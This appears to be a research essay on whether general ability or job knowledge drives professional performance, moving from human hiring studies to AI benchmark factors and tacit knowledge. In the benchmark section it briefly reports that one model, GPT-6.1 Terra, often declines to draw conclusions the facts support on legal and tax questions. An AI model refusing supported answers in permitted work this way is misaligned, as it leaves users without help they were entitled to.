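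Cucina and Hayes argue more convincingly that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance. Using Hunter's data, and correcting for unreliability but not for range restriction, they found that ability correlated 0.27 with ratings and 0.49 with hands-on tests of the same kind of work. In a large US Army project, ability predicted soldiers' core technical proficiency at 0.63 and their ratings at 0.15. Work simulations and supervisors' ratings correlate only about 0.2 with each other, or 0.35 after corrections, so they can hardly be measuring the same thing. Cucina and Hayes also think it absurd that ability would predict pistol marksmanship (0.27) about as well as it predicts overall job performance.

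Sackett's group had objected that a hands-on test shows what people can do at their best, not what they usually do. Cucina and Hayes reply that researchers often tell participants the results are for research only, which gives them little reason to try especially hard. For testing the thesis about expertise, hands-on tests are in one respect the better measure, because they show whether a person can do the task. But they also leave out most of what matters under the rival view. A mechanic who repairs an engine for an examiner doesn't need to know which supplier delivers late or which customer will refuse to pay for a new part.

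### Ability and knowledge together

Ability and knowledge overlap, so their validities can't simply be added. Regression gives each a weight that shows how much it contributes when the other stays the same. If a and k are the validities of ability and knowledge, and c is the correlation between them, then

weight of ability = (a − kc) / (1 − c²)

weight of knowledge = (k − ac) / (1 − c²)

share of differences explained = a × (weight of ability) + k × (weight of knowledge)

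The value of c matters a lot. Sackett and colleagues cite 0.48, close to the 0.50 that Cucina and Hayes calculated, while Hunter's figure for civilians was 0.80.

| Data | a | k | c | Weight of ability | Weight of knowledge | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimates, moderate overlap | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 18% |
| 2022 estimates, large overlap | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.8 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 16% |
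| Ability from this century's data | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 16% |
| Hunter's civilian work samples | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 67% |

Job knowledge gets more weight than general mental ability in every calculation. The calculation that uses this century's estimate for ability is the least trustworthy, because it combines that estimate with an older one for knowledge, and a recent estimate for knowledge might also be lower.

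On Hunter's account, ability improves performance mostly by helping people learn the job, so it can matter even when its weight is near zero. An employer who has already tested two candidates' job knowledge may gain little from their intelligence scores, even though intelligence is a large part of the reason one of them knows more.

The share of performance differences that ability and knowledge together explain varies much more than their relative weights. They account for two-thirds of the differences in Hunter's work samples, but only about a sixth when performance is measured mostly by supervisors' ratings. People who cite hiring research for or against the thesis therefore need to specify which kind of performance they mean.

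### The other five sixths

Part of the unexplained five sixths is measurement error in the tests, which the usual corrections don't remove, so it would be a mistake to read all of it as tacit knowledge. If both tests had a reliability of 0.8 and c were 0.5, correcting for this error too would raise the share explained from 18% to about 21%.

Character and effort account for some of the remaining differences in performance. In the 2022 estimates, validity was 0.31 for integrity tests, 0.24 for a match between a person's interests and the job, and 0.19 for conscientiousness. *Models of Supervisory Job Performance Ratings* (1991) partly confirmed Hunter's model among 4,362 soldiers in nine jobs, but found that problem behaviour had a substantial direct effect on ratings. Narrower mental abilities may contribute too. *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* suggests that earlier researchers found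 no benefit from testing these abilities because they had mostly chosen the ones that overlap most with general ability.

Even a mixture of these measures leaves most of the differences unexplained. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of five common predictors, including ability, conscientiousness and structured interviews, and got 0.47, which corresponds to 22% of the variance. Ratings also depend on the team, the equipment, luck and whether the boss likes someone. If two supervisors share a prejudice, their ratings agree, so correcting for unreliability doesn't remove its effect.

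Procedural, tacit and local knowledge must be part of what remains. The success of structured interviews is a hint that they matter, since a candidate who describes how she handled an angry client shows some procedural knowledge, but she also shows that she is articulate. If years of practice added something large and lasting to expertise, applicants with more relevant experience should perform noticeably better, but the validity of experience as a predictor is 0.07. Supporters of the thesis can say that the addition is small or comes quickly, while supporters of the rival view can say that much of it is local and stops being useful when someone changes employer. The figure fits both explanations, and years are a crude measure of what someone has learned.

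### Evidence within professions

Most of this research is not about professionals. Cucina and Hayes found that only 4% of the Employment Service studies covered jobs requiring a college or advanced degree. Doctors and lawyers also face much tougher selection than most workers. Suppose ability correlates 0.50 with performance among everyone who wants to be a doctor, and medical schools admit a group whose spread of ability is only 40% as wide. Among those admitted, the correlation falls to 0.22, even though each extra point of ability improves performance by the same amount.

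Pilots are the closest case in the hiring literature. In *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, Ree, Carretta and Teachout fitted a model much like Hunter's to data from 3,428 officers in training and found that ability helped the officers acquire job knowledge.

In American studies, the MCAT, the usual medical school entrance test, predicts scores on the first licensing exam fairly well, with a typical correlation of around 0.6. But the MCAT covers a good deal of science as well as reasoning, and both are long written tests, so the correlation is weak evidence about the role of ability alone or about how well doctors care for patients.

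A 2003 British study by Chris McManus and colleagues separated ability from knowledge more cleanly. It covered 511 doctors who had entered Westminster Medical School in London between 1975 and 1982. Their A-levels, the subject exams British pupils take at about 18, predicted how soon they gained specialist qualifications and whether they stayed on the medical register. An intelligence test did not improve either prediction. This fits the regression in which knowledge accounts for the effect of ability, but A-level results also depend on diligence, and the school had already selected these students partly for intelligence.

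Knowledge also seems to matter for patients. In 2024, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared the exam scores of nearly 7,000 American hospital doctors with their patients' outcomes. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam had a seven-day death rate about 8% lower than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the doctors at the end of training showed no clear relationship with deaths. Several of the researchers worked for the board that sets the exam, and an exam built around patient cases tests reasoning as well as facts. Still, the study supports Cucina and Hayes's doubts about ratings, since the exam predicted patient deaths better than the ratings of supervisors who had watched the doctors work.

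Tests seem to predict performance less well in law. In 2011, Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck collected ratings of more than a thousand graduates of two Californian law schools on 26 aspects of a lawyer's work, such as research, negotiation and dealing with clients. Scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, correlated weakly with a few of the 26 and not at all with most. Range restriction and unreliable ratings lower these correlations, so the true relationship is probably stronger, but it would have to be much stronger for a reasoning test to be a good measure of how well lawyers do their work.

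### From selected people to AI systems

These results apply only partly to AI. Licensed doctors differ fairly little in general ability, while AI systems range from small models that run on a phone to frontier models. If AI systems have a single general capability, it could therefore predict very well how they perform in medicine, even if general ability barely distinguishes one doctor from another.

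The unexplained part of the variation in human performance won't carry over directly to language models either. Some of it comes from theft, boredom, ambition and office politics, and we shouldn't expect these to explain the same share of the differences between models. A regression also can't detect the importance of a quality that all professionals share, so an AI system without that quality could fail at work even though the human data gave no sign that it mattered.

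Ability and knowledge correlate at 0.5 or more in people because able people learn faster, and no researcher can give a mediocre reasoner a cardiologist's knowledge overnight. AI developers can come close to this by connecting a small model to a medical library, and they can also withhold the library from a large one, so they don't need to infer causal paths from correlations as Hunter did. A researcher could give a weak model and a strong one the same legal matters, each with and without the relevant law, and compare the four average scores to measure how much capability adds, how much the written law adds, and whether the strong model benefits more from having the law.

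## Do AI models have a single general capability that carries across professions?

Psychologists speak of general mental ability because people who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others. AI researchers speak of general capability for a similar reason. A model that scores well on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, usually scores well on the rest. If this holds for professional work too, a model that is good at finance should also be good at law. If it doesn't, the G in the earlier equation for performance is several quantities, and a developer could raise one without raising the others.

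### A general factor from six models and four tests

A general factor summarizes a table of scores as fully as possible using one number per model. The percentages below come from Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* and cover six models from the second half of 2026. Finance Agent tests research on company filings, and the Excel test covers financial modelling.

| Model | Finance Agent | Excel | Legal research | Tax | General score |
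|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 67.2 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 48.9 | 3.0 |
| Hy4 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 70.0 | 37.5 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 58.8 | 67.8 | 34.1 | 32.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 56.0 | 73.3 | 26.0 | 15.2 | −1.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 20.6 | −2.0 |

The last column is the result of principal component analysis, a standard way to extract such a factor. The method converts each score into standard deviations above or below the average for that test, so that all four tests count on the same scale. It then looks for the weights (whose squares must add up to 1) that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Here the weights are 0.54 for Finance Agent, 0.36 for Excel, 0.55 for legal research and 0.53 for tax. Gemini 4 Carbon is 1.35, 1.29, 1.75 and 1.64 standard deviations above average, so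 its general score is

0.54 × 1.35 + 0.36 × 1.29 + 0.55 × 1.75 + 0.53 × 1.64 = 3.0

Each converted test has a variance of 1, which makes 4 in total. The general scores have a variance of 3.16, so this first component accounts for 3.16/4, or 79%, of the differences in the table. There is also a useful lower limit. If K tests have an average correlation of r, then

share of the first component ≥ (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

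The four tests correlate 0.70 on average, which gives a minimum of 78%.

The share depends heavily on which tests are included. It rises to 95% without the Excel test, because GPT-6.1 Terra comes second on Excel but last on legal research and tax. Vals AI notes that Terra often declines to draw conclusions that the facts support on legal and tax questions. So one model's excessive caution can look like a separate dimension of ability, at least in a table this small.

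### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a full table, but hardly anyone runs every model on every benchmark. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

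Models that have taken two benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. By the formula, its capability is 10 points above the difficulty of the old test and 10 points below that of the new one, so the new test is 20 points harder. A second model that scores 50% on the new test must be 10 points more capable than the first. It should get about 88% on the old test, even if nobody has run it on that test. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

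The formula gives each model only one capability, so the index alone can't show that models have only one. The evidence is how well the formula fits benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. That is impressive, but it was measured on the same scores used to fit the formula. Some of the errors also followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

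### One dimension or several?

Epoch AI has also compared how benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Subject matter therefore seems to make only a modest difference, at least among the categories compared, which were maths, coding, reasoning and "other". These are much closer to one another than medicine is to law, and some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

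In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis of AI models' benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Epoch calls the second component, which was only borderline significant, "Claudiness". It contrasts computer use and office work with video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch estimated missing benchmark scores from similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

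Other researchers have found between one and four dimensions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that the benchmarks are largely redundant.

In the best-known analysis on the other side, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic" and identified three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Yet the tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single component would have covered at least 58% of the variance. Their result is therefore compatible with a large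 general factor. Their better evidence against a single capability is that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at plain language modelling (−0.50).

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used far more data, with answers from 5,055 models to 858 questions, and described three factors: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. This is also weak evidence against a general factor, because the analysis set the number of factors at three and rotated them to line up with groups of questions, which tends to spread any general factor across all three.

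A four-axis extension of the ECI gives each model separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. It predicts missing scores better than a single number does. It also describes human test takers better, since most people find the puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse. But only 6% of its table of scores is filled in, and the axes are stable only with added assumptions, such as that a new release is usually better than the one before.

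### What else could produce the factor?

Models released years apart differ on almost everything, which alone would make benchmark scores correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this effect. Among 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with a typical 40–60% in human test batteries. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark, enough to make the benchmarks correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7 even if they had nothing else in common. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so release date does not fully explain the correlations.

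The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is much weaker. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, but the later group contained only four models. Krakauer also removed the general factor from five benchmarks, found that the remaining scores correlated at −0.24 on average, and took this as a sign of underlying specialisation. However, the general factor was a nearly equal average of the five tests, and removing such an average produces a mean correlation of around −0.25 whatever the data. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond general capability.

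Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. In the statistical model Kearns proposes, size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted results on unseen tasks better than the usual methods did. General capability could still be real, because a larger model may be better at nearly everything. But the result suggests that models of similar size have distinct strengths, and buyers choosing among frontier models are often comparing models of similar size.

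The general factor also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmark designers aim for tests that separate current models from one another and from the next generation. A task on which models never improve is of little use to them, so it rarely gets into an index. If designers add many hard coding tests, the general factor gives more weight to coding, and a model that is good at coding will seem to have gained general capability.

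The explanation that matters most for the thesis is that developers may train for everything at once. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also buy professional data, which suggests the contingent world too, though training on that data could still improve other skills.

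Comparing successive versions of one model is a more direct test. Vals AI compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, Kimi K3. The score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 17.2% to 63.6%, while the scores fell from 46.2% to 37.5% on legal research and from 33.4% to 24.9% on tax. Chance may account for part of the declines. But if coding, law and tax depended mainly on one ability, such a large gain in coding should have brought at least some improvement in the other two.

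### Does rank in finance predict rank in law?

Capability carries across professions for the six models in the first table. They rank in the same order on Finance Agent and legal research, except that the bottom two are swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The pattern is less clear on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which scores each model by the percentage of legal matters on which it met every criterion. Vals AI reports these scores for eleven models that also have Finance Agent scores.

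| Model | Finance Agent | Legal Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.7 | 27.1 |
| Wonder Full | 67.6 | 23.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 67.2 | 17.5 |
| Hy4 | 64.7 | 12.5 |
| Muse Ember | 63.8 | 25.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 61.7 | 15.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 11.7 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 58.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 56.0 | 1.7 |

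The rank correlation is 0.48, but with so few models the true figure could be from about zero to above 0.8. Without Claude Fable 5.2, the measured correlation would be 0.85. Fable's low score may not reflect poor legal knowledge, since the previous version, Fable 5.1, came first on a test of US immigration law. Under all-or-nothing marking, a model that habitually leaves out one required point could fail most matters. Still, a law firm that picked its model by the finance ranking would have chosen one of the worst in the table.

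Model rankings seem to carry over well from one test to another when the models are far apart in capability, but poorly among the leaders. When Vals AI released its legal index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the company's broad Vals Index but ranked 20th of 27 on the legal index. Tests of general ability also distinguish poorly between licensed doctors.

Two tests of the same profession can rank models differently. *Xpertbench* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 first in law with 65.5% and GPT-5.4 clearly first in finance with 84.7%, and concluded that no single model is best for expert work. But in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 83.1% on 87 finance questions, slightly below a Claude model's 83.7%. The Claude model also gave more complete answers (46.0% against 41.4%). Claude Fable 5, which came out during the research, did no better than that model, with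 82.5% and 42.5%. Some of the apparent differences between professions therefore probably come from differences between the tests.

Professional tests have also ranked models from the same family in an unexpected order. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google sells as the more capable model.

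Medicine is harder to compare with other professions. The healthcare test listed in Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) is MedQA, on which frontier models already score above 90%, so it can hardly separate them. Model rankings from other studies don't match well. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the highest ratings from the NYU physicians, whereas the Gemini model in the business study came last of three in finance, with 74.5%. Three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and the studies may have used different model versions.

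*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) used a more suitable design, giving the same models 100 cases in each of four jobs: investment banking associate, consultant, corporate lawyer and primary care physician. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 67.0%, but that doesn't show how closely the models' rankings in the four jobs agree. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) could help with domain knowledge, because it tests the same models on factual questions about health, law and business. If models ranked similarly across fields on the factual questions but not on the casework, the differences between professions would have more to do with how models carry out the work than with what they know.

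## Can tacit professional knowledge be learned from text?

How well a model does professional work may depend on knowledge that professionals never put into words. Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can rarely say how. His best professional example is a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first, the student sees only the heart and ribs while the radiologist talks about marks on the lungs. After a few weeks of listening and looking, the student begins to see the lungs, and then scars and signs of disease, without having learned a rule for finding them.

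A model trained on what experts have told us would seem to lack the knowledge they can't tell us. Whether it does depends on why they can't tell us.

### Lasers and sapphire

The British sociologist Harry Collins has studied this question mostly among physicists. Fetz and Collins (2018) trace the work to his 1971 master's dissertation on how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, then a new device. The design was in the journals, but Commoncog quotes Collins's finding that scientists failed if they used only published papers. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone whose laser already worked. The length of a wire between an electrode and a capacitor mattered, for example, and some builders copied a short wire from a working machine before anyone realised that a long one would stop the laser from firing.

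A later case took much longer to resolve. The Q of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away, and physicists wanted a very high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that a Moscow team had measured values of up to 400 million in sapphire, while for about 20 years nobody in the West measured above roughly 50 million. In 1998, Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow and a Russian physicist spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian physicist returned to Glasgow in June 1999, and after another week's work the group measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

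Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that such visits can pass on. Scientists may keep a trick to themselves, or a journal may have no room for it. Two laboratories may attend to different variables, so one doesn't know what to ask and the other doesn't know what to mention. Some things have to be shown. Scientists may also do something important without realising it matters, as with the laser wire. Finally, people have some abilities, such as speaking grammatically, that they use without knowing how. Much of this knowledge is tacit only for a time, because scientists recognise and explain more of what they do as a field matures.

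In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins reduced the list to three kinds. As Chicago Reference summarises them, relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, and somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins locates the third kind, collective tacit knowledge, in society, with individuals living off it like parasites. Cycling in traffic is an example, since it depends on what drivers and cyclists in that city expect of one another. A professional equivalent might be knowing how hard a lawyer can press a weak argument before the judge loses patience.

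### Knowing the talk without the practice

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that expertise didn't consist of rules. In their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, he and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. A competent driver chooses a plan and decides which features of the road matter to it. An expert simply sees what to do and does it. On this account, an expert who has to state rules for an engineer falls back on the rules of a beginner. That would explain why programs built from interviews with experts seldom matched those experts.

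Dreyfus also predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, partly excuses him because nobody at the time expected that calculating only a little further ahead would be enough. The chess programs won by search, without acquiring a grandmaster's intuition, so the fact that professionals need tacit knowledge for a task doesn't prove that a machine needs it too.

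Dreyfus held that computers couldn't be intelligent because they had no bodies. Collins disagreed, and their dispute helped produce the idea of interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) uses the example of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet Sacks found her completely fluent in spoken language, even when she talked about things she had never done. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) argues that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but an individual can learn it without such a body.

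After years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins answered a set of technical questions alongside one of them, and nine other physicists in the field tried to tell the two apart. Seven couldn't decide, and two took Collins for the physicist. In related experiments, colour-blind people passed as people with normal vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as people who had it. This is probably because colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, while few people hear much talk about perfect pitch.

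Collins and Evans propose a "strong interactional hypothesis" that someone who has learned a field's language but not its practice could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call it a bold conjecture and say they expected to find its limits when they tested blind people, but didn't. If the hypothesis is true, it matters a good deal for law and finance, where much of the product is advice and documents. It would also seem to support the idea that language models could match practitioners in such tests, though Collins resists that conclusion.

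### The argument and the reply

The case against language models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts rely on knowledge that they can't state or haven't stated.
2. Text contains only what its writers have stated.
3. A language model learns only from text.
4. So a language model can't learn the knowledge in premise 1.

The physicists and the X-ray student make the first premise hard to deny. The third is out of date, since developers now also train models on images and on graded attempts at tasks, but it still applies to a system that learns only from text. The weak point is premise 2, because a learner can pick up knowledge from what practitioners write even if no practitioner could state it. For example, English speakers say "a little old house", never "an old little house", though most couldn't give the rule. Their writing follows it anyway, so a child or a language model can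 learn it from examples. Similarly, a radiologist's reports show which marks she mentions and which she passes over, even if she never explains the choice.

Suppose a company has records of 10,000 customer support chats. Agents solved the problem in 80% of the 4,000 chats where they asked what the customer had recently changed, and in 65% of the 6,000 where they didn't ask. Perhaps no agent has noticed the difference. A model trained to imitate only the 7,100 solved chats will still ask the question a little more often than the agents did, because it appears in 3,200 of those chats (45%), compared with 40% of all chats. A training method that rewards solved problems directly could make the model ask it much more often. But if good agents tend to ask the question and solve more problems for some other reason, copying the question won't help the model solve more problems.

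*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system has tacit knowledge if implicitly represented rules causally affect its behaviour. This is a narrower idea than Polanyi's, and applies most naturally to knowledge of language. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down, rather than merely too long to write down. Even if this is right, it doesn't help the case against language models, because a network can store a skill in its parameters without anyone, including its developers, being able to turn the skill into rules.

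Collins accepts much of this. He says that a neural network trained on human writing finds patterns that people put there, and calls this "implicit supervision". His remaining objection is that models aren't brought up as people are. Children and young scientists learn whom to believe from small groups whose members trust each other, whereas a model is trained on the outliers' writing along with everyone else's, and developers have to correct it afterwards.

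Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, apply the objection to expert judgement. In a 2014 study, gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a paper from the fringe of their field. They had relied largely on tacit knowledge built up through conversations in a closed group, which language models can't or don't have access to. This argument is convincing for the early stages of a scientific dispute, when little is in print. But it depends on which conversations someone has recorded, and a transcript might remove part of the objection.

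Their other argument is less persuasive. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, but about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to new human writing about the puzzle or to manual fixes, rather than to better reasoning. They expect models to eventually solve the new version that they wrote themselves, for the same reasons. This explanation is hard to test because it could account for any later success. Models trained to reason at length have also held up better on altered medical questions.

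### Which kinds can text teach?

The reply works best for relational tacit knowledge, as long as the practice left a record. In the laser case, a model trained on every relevant paper in 1971 would have failed as the physicists did, because the papers didn't give the length of the wire. With photographs and measurements of 50 lasers, some of which worked, it might have found the answer before they did.

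Text can give at most interactional expertise when the knowledge is somatic. A model could learn how surgeons talk about tissue resistance and perhaps give sound advice about it, but it couldn't learn from text how hard to pull. A robot might learn that from recordings of force and movement. This limit is serious for surgery, dentistry and nursing, but much less so for tax advice.

The dispute is over whether models can learn a community's collective knowledge from text. The argument that they can is strong where the community does its business in writing. Appeal courts, for example, have published thousands of decisions that show how judges respond to weak arguments. The argument is weaker where people speak frankly only in private, or where norms change faster than developers retrain their models. The unwritten practices of a single firm are even harder to learn from text.

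### What machine learning did to Polanyi's paradox

Economists used Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to explain which jobs computers would replace. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that a machine could do a task only if programmers could specify every step. On their account, bookkeeping was easy to automate, while persuasion and medical diagnosis were difficult. Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014 and used it to explain why computers had displaced many clerical workers while making managers and professionals more productive.

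Machine learning removed the assumption that programmers must be able to state the rules for a task. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a cat or translating a joke, but networks learned to do both from examples. In 2014, Autor discussed machine learning as a possible way round the paradox but doubted how far it would go. The paradox still describes people accurately, but it has become a poor guide to what machines can't do, because developers now need only enough examples of the work and some sign of which ones went well. Drafting contracts may therefore be easier to automate than routine work that nobody records.

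### Customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond tested something close to the reply in a real workplace. They studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a large software company, which introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times, and compared agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. The assistant was based on a GPT model that its developer had trained further on the company's chats, with information about which agents were top performers. It suggested responses in real time, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

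In their 2023 working paper, they report that the assistant raised problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among novices and low-skilled workers (the average is 15% in the version published in 2025). The best and most experienced agents gained little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the habits of the top agents to everyone else. Low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones, and agents who had used the assistant continued to do better when it was temporarily out of service, so they had probably learned from it and not just pasted in its replies. Some of the gain could also have come from faster typing or from product facts, since the assistant linked to technical documents.

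The study is good evidence that text can carry relational tacit knowledge, but support chats are an unusually favourable case. The whole job takes place in writing, the company knows within minutes whether the agent solved the problem, and thousands of workers do nearly the same thing. A barrister's practice has none of these features to the same degree. The size of the gain also depends on how quickly people would have learned anyway, and about four months' experience in a support job is small compared with what a junior doctor has to learn.

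### Payroll data

Payroll evidence seems to point the other way. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). After allowing for shocks to individual firms, the study found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. More experienced workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline.

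Their proposed explanation, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), is that AI may replace codified knowledge, the book-learning that young workers mainly have to offer, but be less able to replace tacit knowledge, "the idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience". If so, tacit knowledge, which the strong form of the thesis treats as a small part of expertise, would be what keeps older workers employed.

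*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in highly exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones, a relative decline of about 19% (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The revision also tests the explanation more directly, finding that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

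Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these patterns are descriptive. The gaps shrink when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gaps are larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a study by Tucker that found that early-career hiring fell just after ChatGPT's release, though some of those declines may also have begun earlier.

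Another difficulty is that the adjustment came mainly through reduced hiring. An employer who expects to need fewer people, for whatever reason, usually stops recruiting before dismissing anyone, and most new recruits are young. That alone would produce a gap between age groups, even if experienced workers knew nothing AI couldn't learn. Experienced workers may also keep their jobs because clients trust them or because someone must take legal responsibility. The contrast between codified and tacit occupations is better evidence, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

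The two sets of results are compatible. An assistant that quickly brings novices up to standard makes each one more productive, and an employer might respond by hiring fewer. Employment studies can show who is losing work, but tests of the work itself are a better guide to whether models have acquired tacit knowledge.

### Tests of professional judgement

Medicine has a test designed for knowledge that doctors find hard to explain. In a script concordance test, named after illness scripts, the candidate reads a short case with a possible diagnosis and a new finding. The candidate then rates, from −2 to +2, how far the finding makes the diagnosis less or more likely. There is no official right answer. A panel of experienced doctors rates the same items, and

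credit for an answer = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular answer

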